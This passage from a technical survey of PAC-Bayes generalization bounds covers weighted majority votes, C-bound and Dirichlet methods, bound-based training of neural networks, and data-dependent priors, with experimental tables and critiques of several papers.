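The Gibbs risk is a weighted average of the voters' individual risks, so minimising it without the divergence term puts all the weight on the best voter. On a large sample, the Gibbs posterior also shifts weight to the best voter, even when that voter is only slightly better than the others.

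A fourth voter that errs on 30% of inputs, with its errors spread evenly over the three thirds, is slightly more accurate than each of the other three. If it is added, a learner that ignores the divergence and minimises the first-order bound therefore gives it all the weight. This lowers the bound from 0.67 to 0.60 but raises the risk of the vote from 0 to 0.30.

The joint error behaves differently because it is a sum over pairs, Σ Q(h)·Q(h′)·e(h, h′), where e(h, h′) is the probability that h and h′ both err. Adding weight to a voter raises the sum more if that voter often errs together with voters that already have weight. In the four-voter example, minimising the second-order bound leaves about 95% of the weight on the original three, and the vote still makes no errors.

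Masegosa and colleagues found the same effect when they optimised the weights of their forests. Minimising the first-order bound improved the certificate but raised the test error on 16 of the 17 datasets. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the test error rose from 0.031 with equal weights to 0.160. The optimisation had put nearly all the weight on a few trees. Minimising the second-order bound gave a test error of 0.032 on MNIST and changed the error by less than half a percentage point on every dataset, but it seldom gave a better vote than equal weights.

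Training used the PAC-Bayes-λ form of the bound, and the final certificate used the kl form. Measuring each pair of trees on a different set of examples can make the objective non-convex, so the descent may stop at a local minimum.

### Minimising the C-bound

Early algorithms minimised the C-bound computed on the sample, without allowing for estimation error. The best known is MinCq, which Germain and colleagues reduced to a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. It requires that the set of voters contain the opposite of every voter, and it fixes the total weight of each pair, so the learner can't take weight away from a pair even if both voters are poor. CB-Boost, a later algorithm, adds voters one at a time.

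Viallard and colleagues made the method self-bounding by minimising three PAC-Bayesian versions of the C-bound with gradient descent:

- The square-root version adds a McAllester-style penalty to the Gibbs risk and subtracts one from the disagreement. It is the easiest to interpret and the loosest.
- The kl version replaces both penalties with inverses of the binary kl.
- The joint version treats a pair of voters as having three outcomes, in which both err, one errs or neither errs. A kl bound for three outcomes gives the set of values of e(Q) and d(Q) that are compatible with the sample, and the certificate is the highest C-bound in that set.

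In the three-voter example, the joint version lowers the certificate from 0.44 to about 0.29, because the values of e(Q) and d(Q) that are worst for the C-bound are unlikely to occur together.

Gradient descent on these objectives needs a constraint that keeps the upper bound on the Gibbs risk below 1/2. If the bound reaches 1/2, the certificate is 1 and small changes in the weights don't alter it, so the gradient is zero. Viallard and colleagues enforce the constraint with a penalty that is small while the constraint holds and grows steeply once it fails. The penalty remains finite, so the gradient still leads back to the permitted region. At every step, the joint version also searches for the compatible pair of values with the highest C-bound, then changes the weights to make that pair incompatible with the sample.

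They tested the three algorithms on 16 two-class datasets. Half of the training data went into growing 100 decision trees, and the other half into choosing the weights and computing the certificate. The averages over the 16 datasets were:

| Method | Test error of the vote | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| C-bound, square-root version | 0.062 | 0.526 |
| C-bound, kl version | 0.065 | 0.434 |
| C-bound, joint version | 0.059 | 0.378 |
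| CB-Boost | 0.061 | 0.405 |
| MinCq | 0.078 | 0.925 |
| Second-order bound | 0.059 | 0.393 |
| First-order bound | 0.083 | 0.313 |

The certificates for CB-Boost and MinCq come from applying the joint version after training. MinCq is too slow for large datasets, so it was trained on only 400 examples there, which partly explains its poor certificates.

The method with the lowest average certificate had the highest average test error. On tic-tac-toe, minimising the first-order bound gave a certificate of 0.511 and a test error of 0.152, compared with 0.610 and 0.056 for the joint C-bound, so choosing by certificate alone would have selected the vote with the higher test error.

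Viallard and colleagues conclude that the joint version tends to give tighter bounds than the second-order method, but their results support this only weakly. The joint version's certificate was lower on three datasets, equal on one and higher on the other 12. Its average certificate was lower because of those three datasets (credit, glass and heart), where its certificates were still 0.80 or more, too high to be useful. On the two-digit MNIST tasks, the two methods had almost the same test errors, and the second-order certificates were slightly lower, for example 0.106 against 0.110 for telling 4s from 9s.

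C-bound methods have also remained mostly limited to two classes. The bound holds for more than two, but the available algorithms rely on the two-class relation between error and disagreement. They are also hard to run on large datasets. For these reasons, Bastian and colleagues still left them out of their comparison in 2026.

The same bounds extend to data with several views, such as the text of a web page and the text of links to it. The learner chooses one posterior over the voters in each view and another over the views. A voter's weight in the final vote is its weight within its view multiplied by the weight of that view. The divergence term in the bound becomes the divergence between the distributions over views plus the weighted average of the divergences within the views. Minimising the second-order bound or the C-bound this way favours combining views whose errors do not overlap.

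### A distribution over votes

All the methods so far draw one or more voters at random and use them to bound the risk of the majority vote. Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound*, instead draw a weight vector at random and have all the voters vote with those weights. The prior and posterior are distributions over weight vectors, so the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem bounds the average risk of the weighted votes directly, without the factor of two or four in the earlier bounds.

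For these distributions they use the Dirichlet family, which is defined on non-negative weights that add up to 1. It has one positive parameter αⱼ per voter. The average weight of voter j is αⱼ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and the larger that sum, the less the weights vary between draws. Under a Dirichlet distribution, the total weight W of any group of voters follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. If a is the sum of the parameters of the voters that are right on an example and b the sum for those that are wrong, then

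Pr[ W ≥ 1/2 ] = I₀.₅(a, b),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which numerical libraries provide. Averaging this over the sample gives the exact expected 0-1 loss of the random vote. Unlike the 0-1 loss of a single vote, it changes smoothly with the parameters, so the learner can run gradient descent on the certificate without a surrogate loss.

In the three-voter example, setting all parameters to 1 makes every weight vector equally likely, and the random vote errs with probability 0.25. This distribution is the prior. If the learner raises all three parameters to 10, the error probability falls to 0.031, the divergence from the prior is 1.6, and the certificate with 10,000 examples is 0.039. Raising them to 30 gives a divergence of 2.6 and a certificate of about 0.003, far below the 0.29 from the joint C-bound.

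The certificate applies to a vote that draws new weights for each prediction. The fixed vote that uses the average weights has at most twice the risk of this randomised vote. Bastian and colleagues have since derived certificates for a weight vector drawn only once.

With more than two labels, the formula gives the probability that at least half the weight is on wrong labels, which overstates the error of the vote. The derivatives of the incomplete beta function can also be slow to compute. As an alternative, Zantedeschi and colleagues average over a few sampled weight vectors and replace the jump at W = 1/2 with a steep S-shaped curve during training.

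They compared their method with learners that minimise the first-order, second-order and binomial bounds. On seven two-class datasets, the voters were threshold rules fixed in advance, ten per feature. On six datasets with more classes, the voters were decision trees. There the learner split the training data in half, grew 100 trees on each half, and used the other half to choose their weights and compute the bound. The table gives the average test error and certificate over ten runs on five of the 13 datasets:

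| Method | Mushrooms | cod-RNA | Adult | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.046 / 0.123 | 0.235 / 0.495 | 0.221 / 0.469 | 0.224 / 0.468 | 0.255 / 0.531 |
| Second-order | 0.046 / 0.213 | 0.229 / 0.606 | 0.170 / 0.533 | 0.143 / 0.444 | 0.211 / 0.583 |
| Binomial (N = 100) | 0.011 / 0.115 | 0.124 / 0.362 | 0.162 / 0.411 | 0.145 / 0.306 | 0.213 / 0.440 |
| Dirichlet, exact | 0.014 / 0.049 | 0.118 / 0.152 | 0.225 / 0.249 | 0.145 / 0.155 | 0.213 / 0.224 |

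The Dirichlet method had the lowest certificate on all 13 datasets, often by a factor of two or more. On MNIST its certificate was one percentage point above the test error. The test errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, were much higher than the 0.03 and 0.12 that Masegosa's group measured for forests with equal weights. This is probably because an example counts as an error whenever voters with at least half of the total weight are wrong.

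The votes were no more accurate than those of the better baselines. On Adult, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the Dirichlet method had an error of 0.225, compared with 0.162 for the binomial method. The sampled version had an error of 0.2407 in all ten runs. About 24% of the people in the dataset earn more than $50,000, so this version seems to have given everyone the same answer. Its certificate of 0.268 was still far lower than the binomial method's 0.411.

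Bastian and colleagues reran these methods on 15 datasets in 2026 and found the same pattern. The Dirichlet method always had a lower certificate than the three older ones, but the binomial method had the lowest test error on seven of the nine two-class datasets.

Zantedeschi and colleagues suspect that noise in the data is responsible. Their objective is close to the 0-1 loss, which treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous vote. They tested this on an artificial problem with two interlocking half-circles, where no single threshold rule classifies well but a combination of many separates the classes perfectly. Their method clearly beat the first-order and second-order learners, which concentrated their weight on a few rules. As they added noise to the inputs, the advantage shrank and then disappeared.

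Another weakness is that the divergence between Dirichlet distributions grows with the number of voters, whereas the divergence between a distribution over single voters and a uniform prior is at most the logarithm of that number. On the half-circles, both the error and the certificate of the Dirichlet method gradually worsened as the number of rules increased. The divergence also does not account for overlap between voters, so a hundred near-copies of one voter increase it as much as a hundred different ones. Zantedeschi and colleagues suggest learning a small set of strong voters from part of the data, which keeps the divergence low without making the vote less accurate.

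## Training neural networks on a PAC-Bayes bound

A formula gives the empirical risk of the random classifier for a linear classifier with Gaussian weights and for a Dirichlet distribution over votes. No such formula exists for a neural network, which passes its input through several layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear function between them, so the learner has to estimate the empirical risk and its gradient by drawing weights at random. Rivasplata and colleagues call this approach "PAC-Bayes with backprop", after backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradient of a network's loss with respect to its weights.

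### One training run

The settings here come from experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on the ten digits of MNIST, with 60,000 training images. Their network has two hidden layers of 600 units each and about 840,000 weights.

The learner draws a random initial value for every weight, as in ordinary training. The prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian centred on its initial value, with the same standard deviation σ₀ for all weights. The initial values do not depend on the data, so the theorem still holds when the prior is centred on them. The posterior also gives each weight an independent Gaussian, with its own mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. The learner adjusts both numbers for every weight, starting from the prior's values.

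Because the weights are independent, the divergence is a sum over them:

KL(Q‖P) = ½ · Σⱼ [ (μⱼ − μ₀ⱼ)²/σ₀² + σⱼ²/σ₀² − 1 − ln(σⱼ²/σ₀²) ],

where μ₀ⱼ is the initial value of weight j. The first term grows as the mean moves away from its initial value. The other three together grow as the noise on the weight becomes larger or smaller than the prior's.

At each training step, the learner draws a standard Gaussian number vⱼ for each weight and sets

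wⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ·vⱼ.

This trick, called reparametrisation, puts all the randomness into vⱼ, so the sampled weight changes smoothly with μⱼ and σⱼ. If backpropagation gives a gradient gⱼ for the weight wⱼ, the gradient is gⱼ for the mean and gⱼ·vⱼ for the standard deviation. Over many draws, these average to the gradient of the random network's expected loss, so one draw per step is enough. To keep σⱼ positive, the learner sets σⱼ = ln(1 + exp(ρⱼ)) and adjusts ρⱼ. A step takes at most about twice as much computation as in ordinary training.

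The 0-1 loss gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a network's weights usually changes none of its predictions. The learner replaces it with a surrogate loss, the cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. To keep this loss between 0 and 1, the learner raises any probability below 0.00001 to that value and divides the loss by ln 100,000, or 11.5. The loss is then 0.009 when the true label has probability 0.9, 0.06 when it has probability 0.5, and 1 when it has probability 0.00001 or less.

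The learner estimates the surrogate risk on a mini-batch of 250 images, inserts this estimate and the divergence into a closed-form bound, such as the quadratic bound, and takes a gradient step. The n in the bound is the full 60,000 images. Training passes through the data 100 times, or 24,000 steps. The bound is not linear in the empirical risk, so a mini-batch gives a slightly biased gradient, but this affects only which posterior the learner finds.

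After training, the learner computes a separate certificate for the 0-1 loss. It draws 150,000 networks from the final posterior and averages their errors on the training images. After adding a small allowance for sampling error, it inverts the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem by bisection. The resulting certificate is valid whatever objective the learner minimised. With the quadratic objective, the random network misclassified 9.5% of the training images and the divergence was about 8,300, or 0.138 per image, which gave a certificate of 0.316.

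The surrogate loss also has a certificate, 0.203 in this run, but it is not itself a bound on the error rate. A network misclassifies an image when it gives some other label a higher probability than the true one, and the surrogate loss on that image can be as low as 0.06. Converting the certificate into a bound on the error rate therefore means dividing it by 0.06, which gives 3.4, a useless bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

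### Why the divergence grows with the network

Every weight adds a term to the divergence. Halving the standard deviation of one weight adds 0.32, but halving all 840,000 adds about 266,000, or 4.4 per training image. Even a network with no training errors would then have a certificate of about 0.99. In the run above, the average weight contributed only 0.01, equivalent to moving its mean by 0.14σ₀ without changing its standard deviation.

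The noise level σ₀ therefore has to suit the whole network. Raising it reduces the bound's penalty for moving the means, but makes the random network's predictions less reliable. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried seven values between 0.005 and 0.1 and found that larger ones made training unstable.

A weight that the network does not need can keep its initial value and the prior's noise, in which case it adds nothing to the divergence. The divergence therefore need not grow in proportion to the number of weights. But the noise on all the weights, including the unused ones, passes through the later layers, and the learner must reduce it wherever it disturbs the predictions.

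### From two hidden units to two million weights

In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp trained small networks by minimising the squared error plus a KL divergence between two distributions over the weights, but they did not compute error bounds. In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana used the PAC-Bayes theorem to bound the error of networks with two hidden units trained on several hundred examples. They trained a network as usual, then measured how far they could change each weight on its own before the training error rose by more than about 1%. Their posterior was a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with more noise on the weights they could change more, and their prior was a Gaussian centred on zero. They minimised the bound only to choose the width of the prior.

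Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, explain why this method does not work for large networks. With hundreds of thousands of weights, changing any one of them barely affects the training error, so testing them one at a time does not show how much noise they tolerate together. Dziugaite and Roy instead adjusted all the means and noise levels by gradient descent on a Pinsker-type bound.

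They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. They first trained each network in the ordinary way, then took 200,000 steps on the bound, starting from the trained weights. The table shows the results, with the last row for a network trained on random labels:

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, ordinary network | Test error, random network | Divergence | Certificate |
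|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.503 | 201,131 | vacuous |

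As far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, these were the first non-vacuous certificates for networks with more weights than training examples. The VC dimension of a network is usually at least its number of weights, and on MNIST a VC bound is already vacuous with 72 units in the first hidden layer. They also tried a bound based on the size of the weights, but it became vacuous during the first pass through the data. Their certificates were five to seven times the random network's test error. Increasing the number of weights sevenfold, from 326,000 to 2,384,000, increased the divergence by half.

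The random labels test whether the bound depends on there being something to learn. Ordinary training reduced the error on the randomly labelled training images to 0.007, but no classifier can do better than 0.5 on new ones. Minimising the bound raised the random network's training error to 0.112 and still left a divergence of about 200,000, so the bound was vacuous, as it should be when there is nothing to learn.

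Dziugaite and Roy were also the first of these groups to centre the prior on the random initial weights, which gave much better bounds. Reordering a network's 600 hidden units, together with their weights, leaves its predictions unchanged, so many weight settings give the same function. Random initialisation already distinguishes the units, and training seldom undoes this, so the trained weights should lie closer to the initial weights than to zero. A learner with a zero-centred prior could in principle spread its posterior over all 600! orderings, but this would lower the divergence by at most ln(600!), or about 3,200, and Dziugaite and Roy judged the computation intractable.

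Rivasplata and colleagues replaced Pinsker's bound with the quadratic and PAC-Bayes-λ bounds in 2019 and moved to all ten MNIST digits. They reported a test error of 0.014 and a certificate of 0.023, with priors they described as data-free. With 50,000 examples, a certificate of 0.023 requires a divergence of at most about 1,150, even if the network makes no training errors. Dziugaite and Roy's posteriors had divergences above 5,000 on an easier problem. Two of the three researchers also worked on the 2021 paper by Pérez-Ortiz's group, where a similar network had a certificate of 0.316 with a data-free prior and 0.028 with a prior learned from half the data. The 2019 result is therefore not a reliable guide to what a data-free prior can achieve.

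In the 2019 paper, Rivasplata's group was more cautious about CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The certificates in the first experiments were about three times the test error, and the group concluded that more work was needed before anyone could claim self-bounding learning. They identified the KL term as the biggest problem, especially for larger networks, and suggested tying weights together or learning the prior from data.

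### What the KL weight does

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared the objectives under the same conditions in 2021. The table gives their MNIST results for the 840,000-weight network with data-free priors. The certificate and the two errors before it are for the random network, and the mean network uses the posterior means as fixed weights:

| Training objective | Divergence per image | Test error, mean network | Training error | Test error | Certificate |
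|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.153 | 0.141 | 0.330 |
| Quadratic | 0.138 | 0.056 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.316 |
| PAC-Bayes-λ | 0.186 | 0.043 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.328 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.686 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.552 |

Ordinary training of the same network gave a test error of 0.015. The random network with the lowest certificate made six times as many errors, and its mean network, which the certificate does not cover, made nearly four times as many. A small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, did better on every measure. Its certificate was 0.217 and its test error was 0.051, compared with a test error of 0.009 after ordinary training. Replacing the Gaussians with Laplace distributions made no consistent difference.

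Bayes by Backprop, which Charles Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015, minimises

R̂(Q) + η · KL(Q‖P)/n,

where R̂(Q) is the average surrogate loss. An approximation to Bayesian inference gives η = 1, but Blundell's group treated η as a setting to tune. Values below 1 let the posterior move further from the prior, and the practice is known as KL attenuation. The run in the table used η = 0.1.

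The same factor η can multiply the divergence in any of the bounds. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained their convolutional network on the quadratic bound with η at 0.001 or less. The divergence per image rose from 0.104 to 0.217, the random network's test error fell from 0.051 to 0.031, and the certificate rose from 0.217 to 0.282. The certificate remains valid however small η was, because η applies only during training and the final certificate includes the whole divergence. A practitioner can therefore lower η to get a more accurate classifier with a looser certificate, until the certificate is too loose to be useful.

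### Why the surrogate loss leads to a different posterior

In ordinary training, cross-entropy can stand in for the error rate because a network that brings it close to zero also makes few errors. A learner that minimises a bound stops much earlier, when a lower loss no longer makes up for the added divergence from the prior. Where it stops depends on the scale of the loss.

García-Pérez and colleagues examined this in October 2025, using only priors that did not depend on the data. They trained the same type of MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 600 units, by minimising the exact kl certificate for the surrogate loss. The trained network had a surrogate loss of 0.058 and a training error of 0.207, about 3.6 times as large. The two quantities stayed roughly proportional throughout a run.

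At this posterior, reducing the surrogate loss by another 0.01 improves the surrogate's certificate if the divergence per example rises by less than 0.012. The same reduction lowers the training error by about 0.036, which would improve the 0-1 certificate even if the divergence per example rose by as much as 0.027. The learner therefore rejects many changes to the posterior that would improve the certificate it finally reports.

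Their correction starts from the exact gradient for the 0-1 certificate, in which the gradient of the training error is missing. They replace it with the gradient of the surrogate loss multiplied by the current ratio of the two losses, which they estimate from running averages. A second approach is to put a weight η on the divergence and tune it. The table shows the resulting 0-1 certificates:

| Objective | Surrogate loss | Corrected for the 0-1 loss | Tuned KL weight |
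|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.425 | 0.345 | 0.315 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.315 |
| Exact kl | 0.356 | 0.325 | 0.315 |

All three objectives reach the same certificate once η is tuned. They differ only in how heavily they weigh the divergence against the loss, and η can make up the difference near the best posterior. Because the best η can be greater than 1, García-Pérez's group prefers the name "KL modulation". As with the SVM's C, trying many values of η does not loosen the certificate. The choice among closed-form bounds therefore matters mainly when the extra training runs are impractical.

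In the first column, the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound gave a lower 0-1 certificate than the exact objective it approximates. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the bound giving the divergence too little weight, which would offset the bias of the surrogate loss. But at the posteriors they report, the formulas show that the bound gives the divergence more weight than the exact objective does. For a surrogate loss of 0.058 and a K of 0.052, the exchange rate is 0.96 for the bound and 1.17 for the exact objective. Training noise or different prior widths in the selected runs may explain the result better.

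The improvement from 0.425 to 0.315 also overstates the progress, because the quadratic objective had already reached 0.316 on the same architecture in 2021, without a correction or a tuned η. The 2021 search covered a wider range of prior widths and several learning rates and momentum settings, so the 2025 baseline was probably poorly tuned. For fully connected networks with data-free priors, the best MNIST certificate barely changed between 2021 and 2025.

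The accuracy is poor for MNIST. In the 2025 runs on the surrogate loss, the random and mean networks had test errors of 0.292 and 0.141 for the quadratic objective, 0.163 and 0.096 for the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound, and 0.197 and 0.110 for the exact certificate. In the tuned runs, the certificate and the divergence together imply a training error of 0.11 to 0.12, far above the test error of 0.015 that ordinary training gives.

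### CIFAR-10 without a learned prior

García-Pérez and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks, using the correction for the 0-1 loss. Guessing gives an error of 0.9. The last column is the training error of the random network trained on the exact certificate:

| Network | Weights | Quadratic | Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | Exact kl | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
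| 4 layers | 9,946 | 0.841 | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.587 |
| 4 layers | 315,722 | 0.823 | 0.773 | 0.758 | 0.576 |
| 5 layers | 12,266 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | 0.756 | 0.601 |

They describe these as the first non-vacuous certificates for neural networks on CIFAR-10. This can be true only for data-free priors, because Pérez-Ortiz's group had obtained much lower certificates in 2021 with priors learned from part of the data.

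A certificate of 0.74 is better than guessing, but the classifier it covers gets more than half of its training images wrong. In 2021, a nine-layer network with about six million weights had a test error of 0.195 after ordinary training. Most of the gap between 0.74 and 0.195 arises because training on the bound limits how much the network learns. For the 9,946-weight network, the certificate is 0.15 above the training error, which is 0.39 above the nine-layer network's test error.

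Adding depth did more harm than adding weights. Going from 9,946 to 315,722 weights at the same depth raised the lowest certificate by only 0.02. One extra layer, with barely more weights, made two of the three objectives fail completely, with a final divergence of zero. At the prior, a network's predictions are no better than chance, and the first steps away from it increase the divergence before they remove many errors. If the objective gives the divergence too much weight, training returns to the prior and stays there. Networks with nine or more layers, like those in the 2021 experiments, have vacuous certificates unless part of the data is used to build the prior.

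Across ten random starts, the certificates usually varied much less than the error of the initial network. García-Pérez and colleagues conclude that good posteriors are spread fairly evenly through the space of weights, and that the KL term confines the search to a small region around the start. They attribute the problem to the KL divergence, which depends on the full number of weights even though the functions a network learns vary along far fewer directions. They think PAC-Bayes in its present form is very unlikely to explain why deep learning works so well.

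### A claim of certificates that ignore the number of weights

Vashishtha's October 2026 preprint, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, reports much lower figures for MNIST with all ten digits. Five networks with 101,770 to 4,203,522 weights have certificates of 8.8% to 10.3% and test errors of 0.8% to 2.6%. A linear classifier has a certificate of 16.1%.

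The method puts its prior on data distributions instead of network weights, using a Dirichlet process, which extends the Dirichlet distribution to continuous spaces. A draw from the posterior consists of the training examples with random importance weights, plus a very small share of synthetic examples. Training on this draw produces a random network. The predictor in the theorem is therefore a Gibbs classifier, not the network trained once on the real data or a network with noisy weights. For each prediction, it draws a new reweighted dataset and uses the network that training on it would produce.

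Vashishtha trained the networks with a standard optimiser and computed the bound afterwards, so the bound did not affect training. Even if the bound were valid, the method would be self-bounding only in Freund's original sense. In all six cases, the certificate is the reported training error plus exactly 8.70 percentage points. These training errors seem to come from the network trained once on the full dataset, but the theorem requires an average over networks trained on posterior draws.

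The theorem's proof also has a gap. It correctly starts from the fact that feeding draws from two distributions through the same training procedure cannot increase the divergence between them. The divergence between the two distributions over network weights is therefore at most the divergence between the prior and the posterior over data distributions. But Vashishtha does not compute this second divergence. He divides the space of images into 256 cells and compares only the total mass that the prior and the posterior give to each cell. This coarser comparison can only make the divergence smaller, so the result may be lower than the divergence between the distributions over network weights, which the theorem needs to bound from above.

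In this case the full divergence is infinite, because every draw from the posterior gives positive weight to the actual training images. A draw from the prior, whose synthetic examples come from a uniform distribution, has probability zero of including any particular image. The computed penalty would grow without limit with more and smaller cells, so the figure of 8.70 points depends on using 256 cells and provides no guarantee about the risk.

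The preprint compares its figures with a weight-based PAC-Bayes bound that reaches 947% for the largest network. That baseline adds equal noise to every weight of a network trained in the ordinary way, not on the bound, and uses a prior with a standard deviation of 1. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 0.223 for 2.4 million weights, on the two-class problem, is a fairer indication of how tight a weight-based bound can be.

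Random labels show the problem without reference to the proof. The penalty depends only on how many images fall into each cell, so replacing all the labels with random digits would leave it at 8.70 points. A large enough network could memorise those labels and receive a certificate of about 9%, although its risk on new images would be 90%.

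## Priors learned from data, and the comparison with a held-out test set

With a data-free prior, certificates for neural networks are loose mostly because training moves the weights far from their random starting values, and the bound grows with that distance. A prior centred close to the final weights would remove most of this increase. Predicting the final weights requires data, so researchers have looked for ways to use data to choose the prior while keeping the bound valid.

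### A prior that has seen the examples in the bound

Simply centring the prior on the trained weights does not work. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on 55,000 images with random labels. It memorised the sample, with a training error of 0.007, but its risk was 0.5. Suppose the learner centres the prior on these trained weights, adds too little noise to change any prediction, and uses the same distribution as the posterior. The divergence is then zero. At δ = 0.05 the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem is ln(2√n/δ)/n = 0.00017, which gives a certificate of 0.009 for a classifier that is wrong half the time.

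The proof fails at Z(S), the average of exp(n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h))) over the prior. The average of Z(S) over samples is guaranteed to be at most 2√n only if the prior does not depend on the sample. Here the prior puts all its weight on a classifier that training selected for its low error on the same sample. Z(S) is then about e^35,800, while the theorem requires it to be at most 2√n/δ, or about 9,400.

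### Training the prior on a separate part of the sample

Ambroladze and colleagues proposed the standard remedy in 2006. The learner builds the prior from n₀ of the n examples and computes the bound on the others. Once the first n₀ examples are drawn, the prior is fixed, and the remaining ones are a fresh sample as far as it is concerned. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q,

kl( R̂₂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√(n − n₀)/δ) ] / (n − n₀),

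where R̂₂ is the empirical risk on the examples that the prior has not seen. The posterior may still depend on all n examples.

The drawback is that examples used to train the prior no longer count towards the denominator. In the running example, which has 10,000 examples and a divergence of 200, training the prior on half of the data lowers K only if it brings the divergence below 96. Ambroladze and colleagues found that giving up those examples was not always worthwhile.

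Learning the prior from half of the data tightens the certificate considerably when that half is enough to find nearly the same classifier. For a linear classifier with a Gaussian prior centred on w₀ instead of zero, the divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/2. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.2 on all 10,000 training points, the best certificate was 0.016, at a divergence of 128. If half of the points yield a w₀ at a distance of 4 from w, the divergence falls to 8 and the certificate to 0.005.

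For neural networks the gain is larger. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior's means on half of the MNIST images using ordinary training with dropout, which switches off random units to prevent overfitting. They then started the posterior at the prior and minimised a PAC-Bayes bound. For the 840,000-weight network and the quadratic objective, learning the prior reduced the certificate from 0.316 to 0.028 and the random network's test error from 0.092 to 0.020. For the small convolutional network, the certificate fell from 0.217 to 0.016 and the test error from 0.051 to 0.010. On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer network with about 13 million weights and a prior trained on 70% of the data had a certificate of 0.167 and a test error of 0.148.

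Could a sufficiently good guess, made before seeing any data, do as well? For a given learning algorithm, the fixed prior that gives the lowest linear bound on average is the average of the algorithm's posteriors over all possible samples. Nobody can compute this ideal prior, because it depends on the unknown distribution. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* proves that even the ideal prior can lose to one that depends on part of the sample. Let I be the posterior's average divergence from the ideal fixed prior, and I_m its average divergence from the best prior that depends on m of the examples. Apart from any difference in empirical risk between the two sets of examples, using the m examples for the prior gives the better bound when

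( I_m + ln(1/δ) ) / (n − m) < ( I + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

The paper's example is a linear classifier that makes one pass over 100 examples, each containing a clear signal and 1,000 dimensions of noise. The step size is 1/t at the t-th example, so the earliest examples leave the most noise in the weights, and the first 24 contribute 98% of its variance. A fixed prior cannot include that noise, and even the best one gives a bound above 1. A prior that depends on the first 24 examples contains most of the noise and lowers the bound to about 0.15.

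Stochastic gradient descent on real networks behaves somewhat like this. The researchers centred the posterior on the weights SGD reached with the full training set and the prior on the weights it reached with a fraction of it. Both runs processed the shared examples first and in the same order, which made the final weights much more predictable. Their best MNIST certificate for a network trained this way was about 0.11, compared with 0.46 in earlier work. They did not use the bound in training. Certificates became looser the longer training continued, probably because the late steps moved the weights in ways that could not be predicted from the partial run.

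### Letting every example count in the bound

Splitting the sample wastes information because the examples used to train the prior no longer count in the bound. In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy tried to avoid this by training the prior on the whole sample under a constraint called differential privacy. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Such a prior can depend only weakly on the sample, and a correction term in the bound accounts for that dependence.

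The correction adds a little more than ε²/2 to K, which severely limits what the prior can learn. Suppose the learner draws the prior's centre from a distribution proportional to exp(−τ·R̂(h)). One example changes τ·R̂(h) by at most τ/n, so ε is at most 2τ/n. With 10,000 examples and τ = 500, ε is 0.1 and the correction is about 0.005, but a classifier must make 100 extra errors for its probability to drop by a factor of 150. With τ = 5,000, ten extra errors have the same effect, but ε is 1 and the correction alone exceeds 0.5.

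Dziugaite and Roy's results on MNIST show this trade-off. One setting gave a certificate of 0.21 and a test error of 0.12, and another gave a certificate of 0.65 and a test error of 0.06. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who used the same architecture, also note that the guarantee is incomplete, because the noisy gradient descent that produced the prior satisfies differential privacy only in the limit of infinitely many steps, and Dziugaite and Roy had no proof for a finite run.

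Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019) let the two halves of the sample serve each other. One prior, P₁, comes from the first half and is used to bound the risk on the second. The other, P₂, comes from the second half and is used on the first. In the kl form, giving each bound half of δ and averaging the two yields

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P₁) + KL(Q‖P₂) + 2·ln(4√(n/2)/δ) ] / n.

The denominator is n again, but the bound now contains two divergences. If they are equal, the penalty is slightly higher than with a single split, but every example counts in the empirical risk. The posterior must also lie close to both priors. This is feasible for linear classifiers, where two halves of a large sample lead to similar weights. Two separately trained neural networks usually end up far apart in weight space, even when trained on the same data, so a single Gaussian cannot be close to both.

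### Recursive PAC-Bayes

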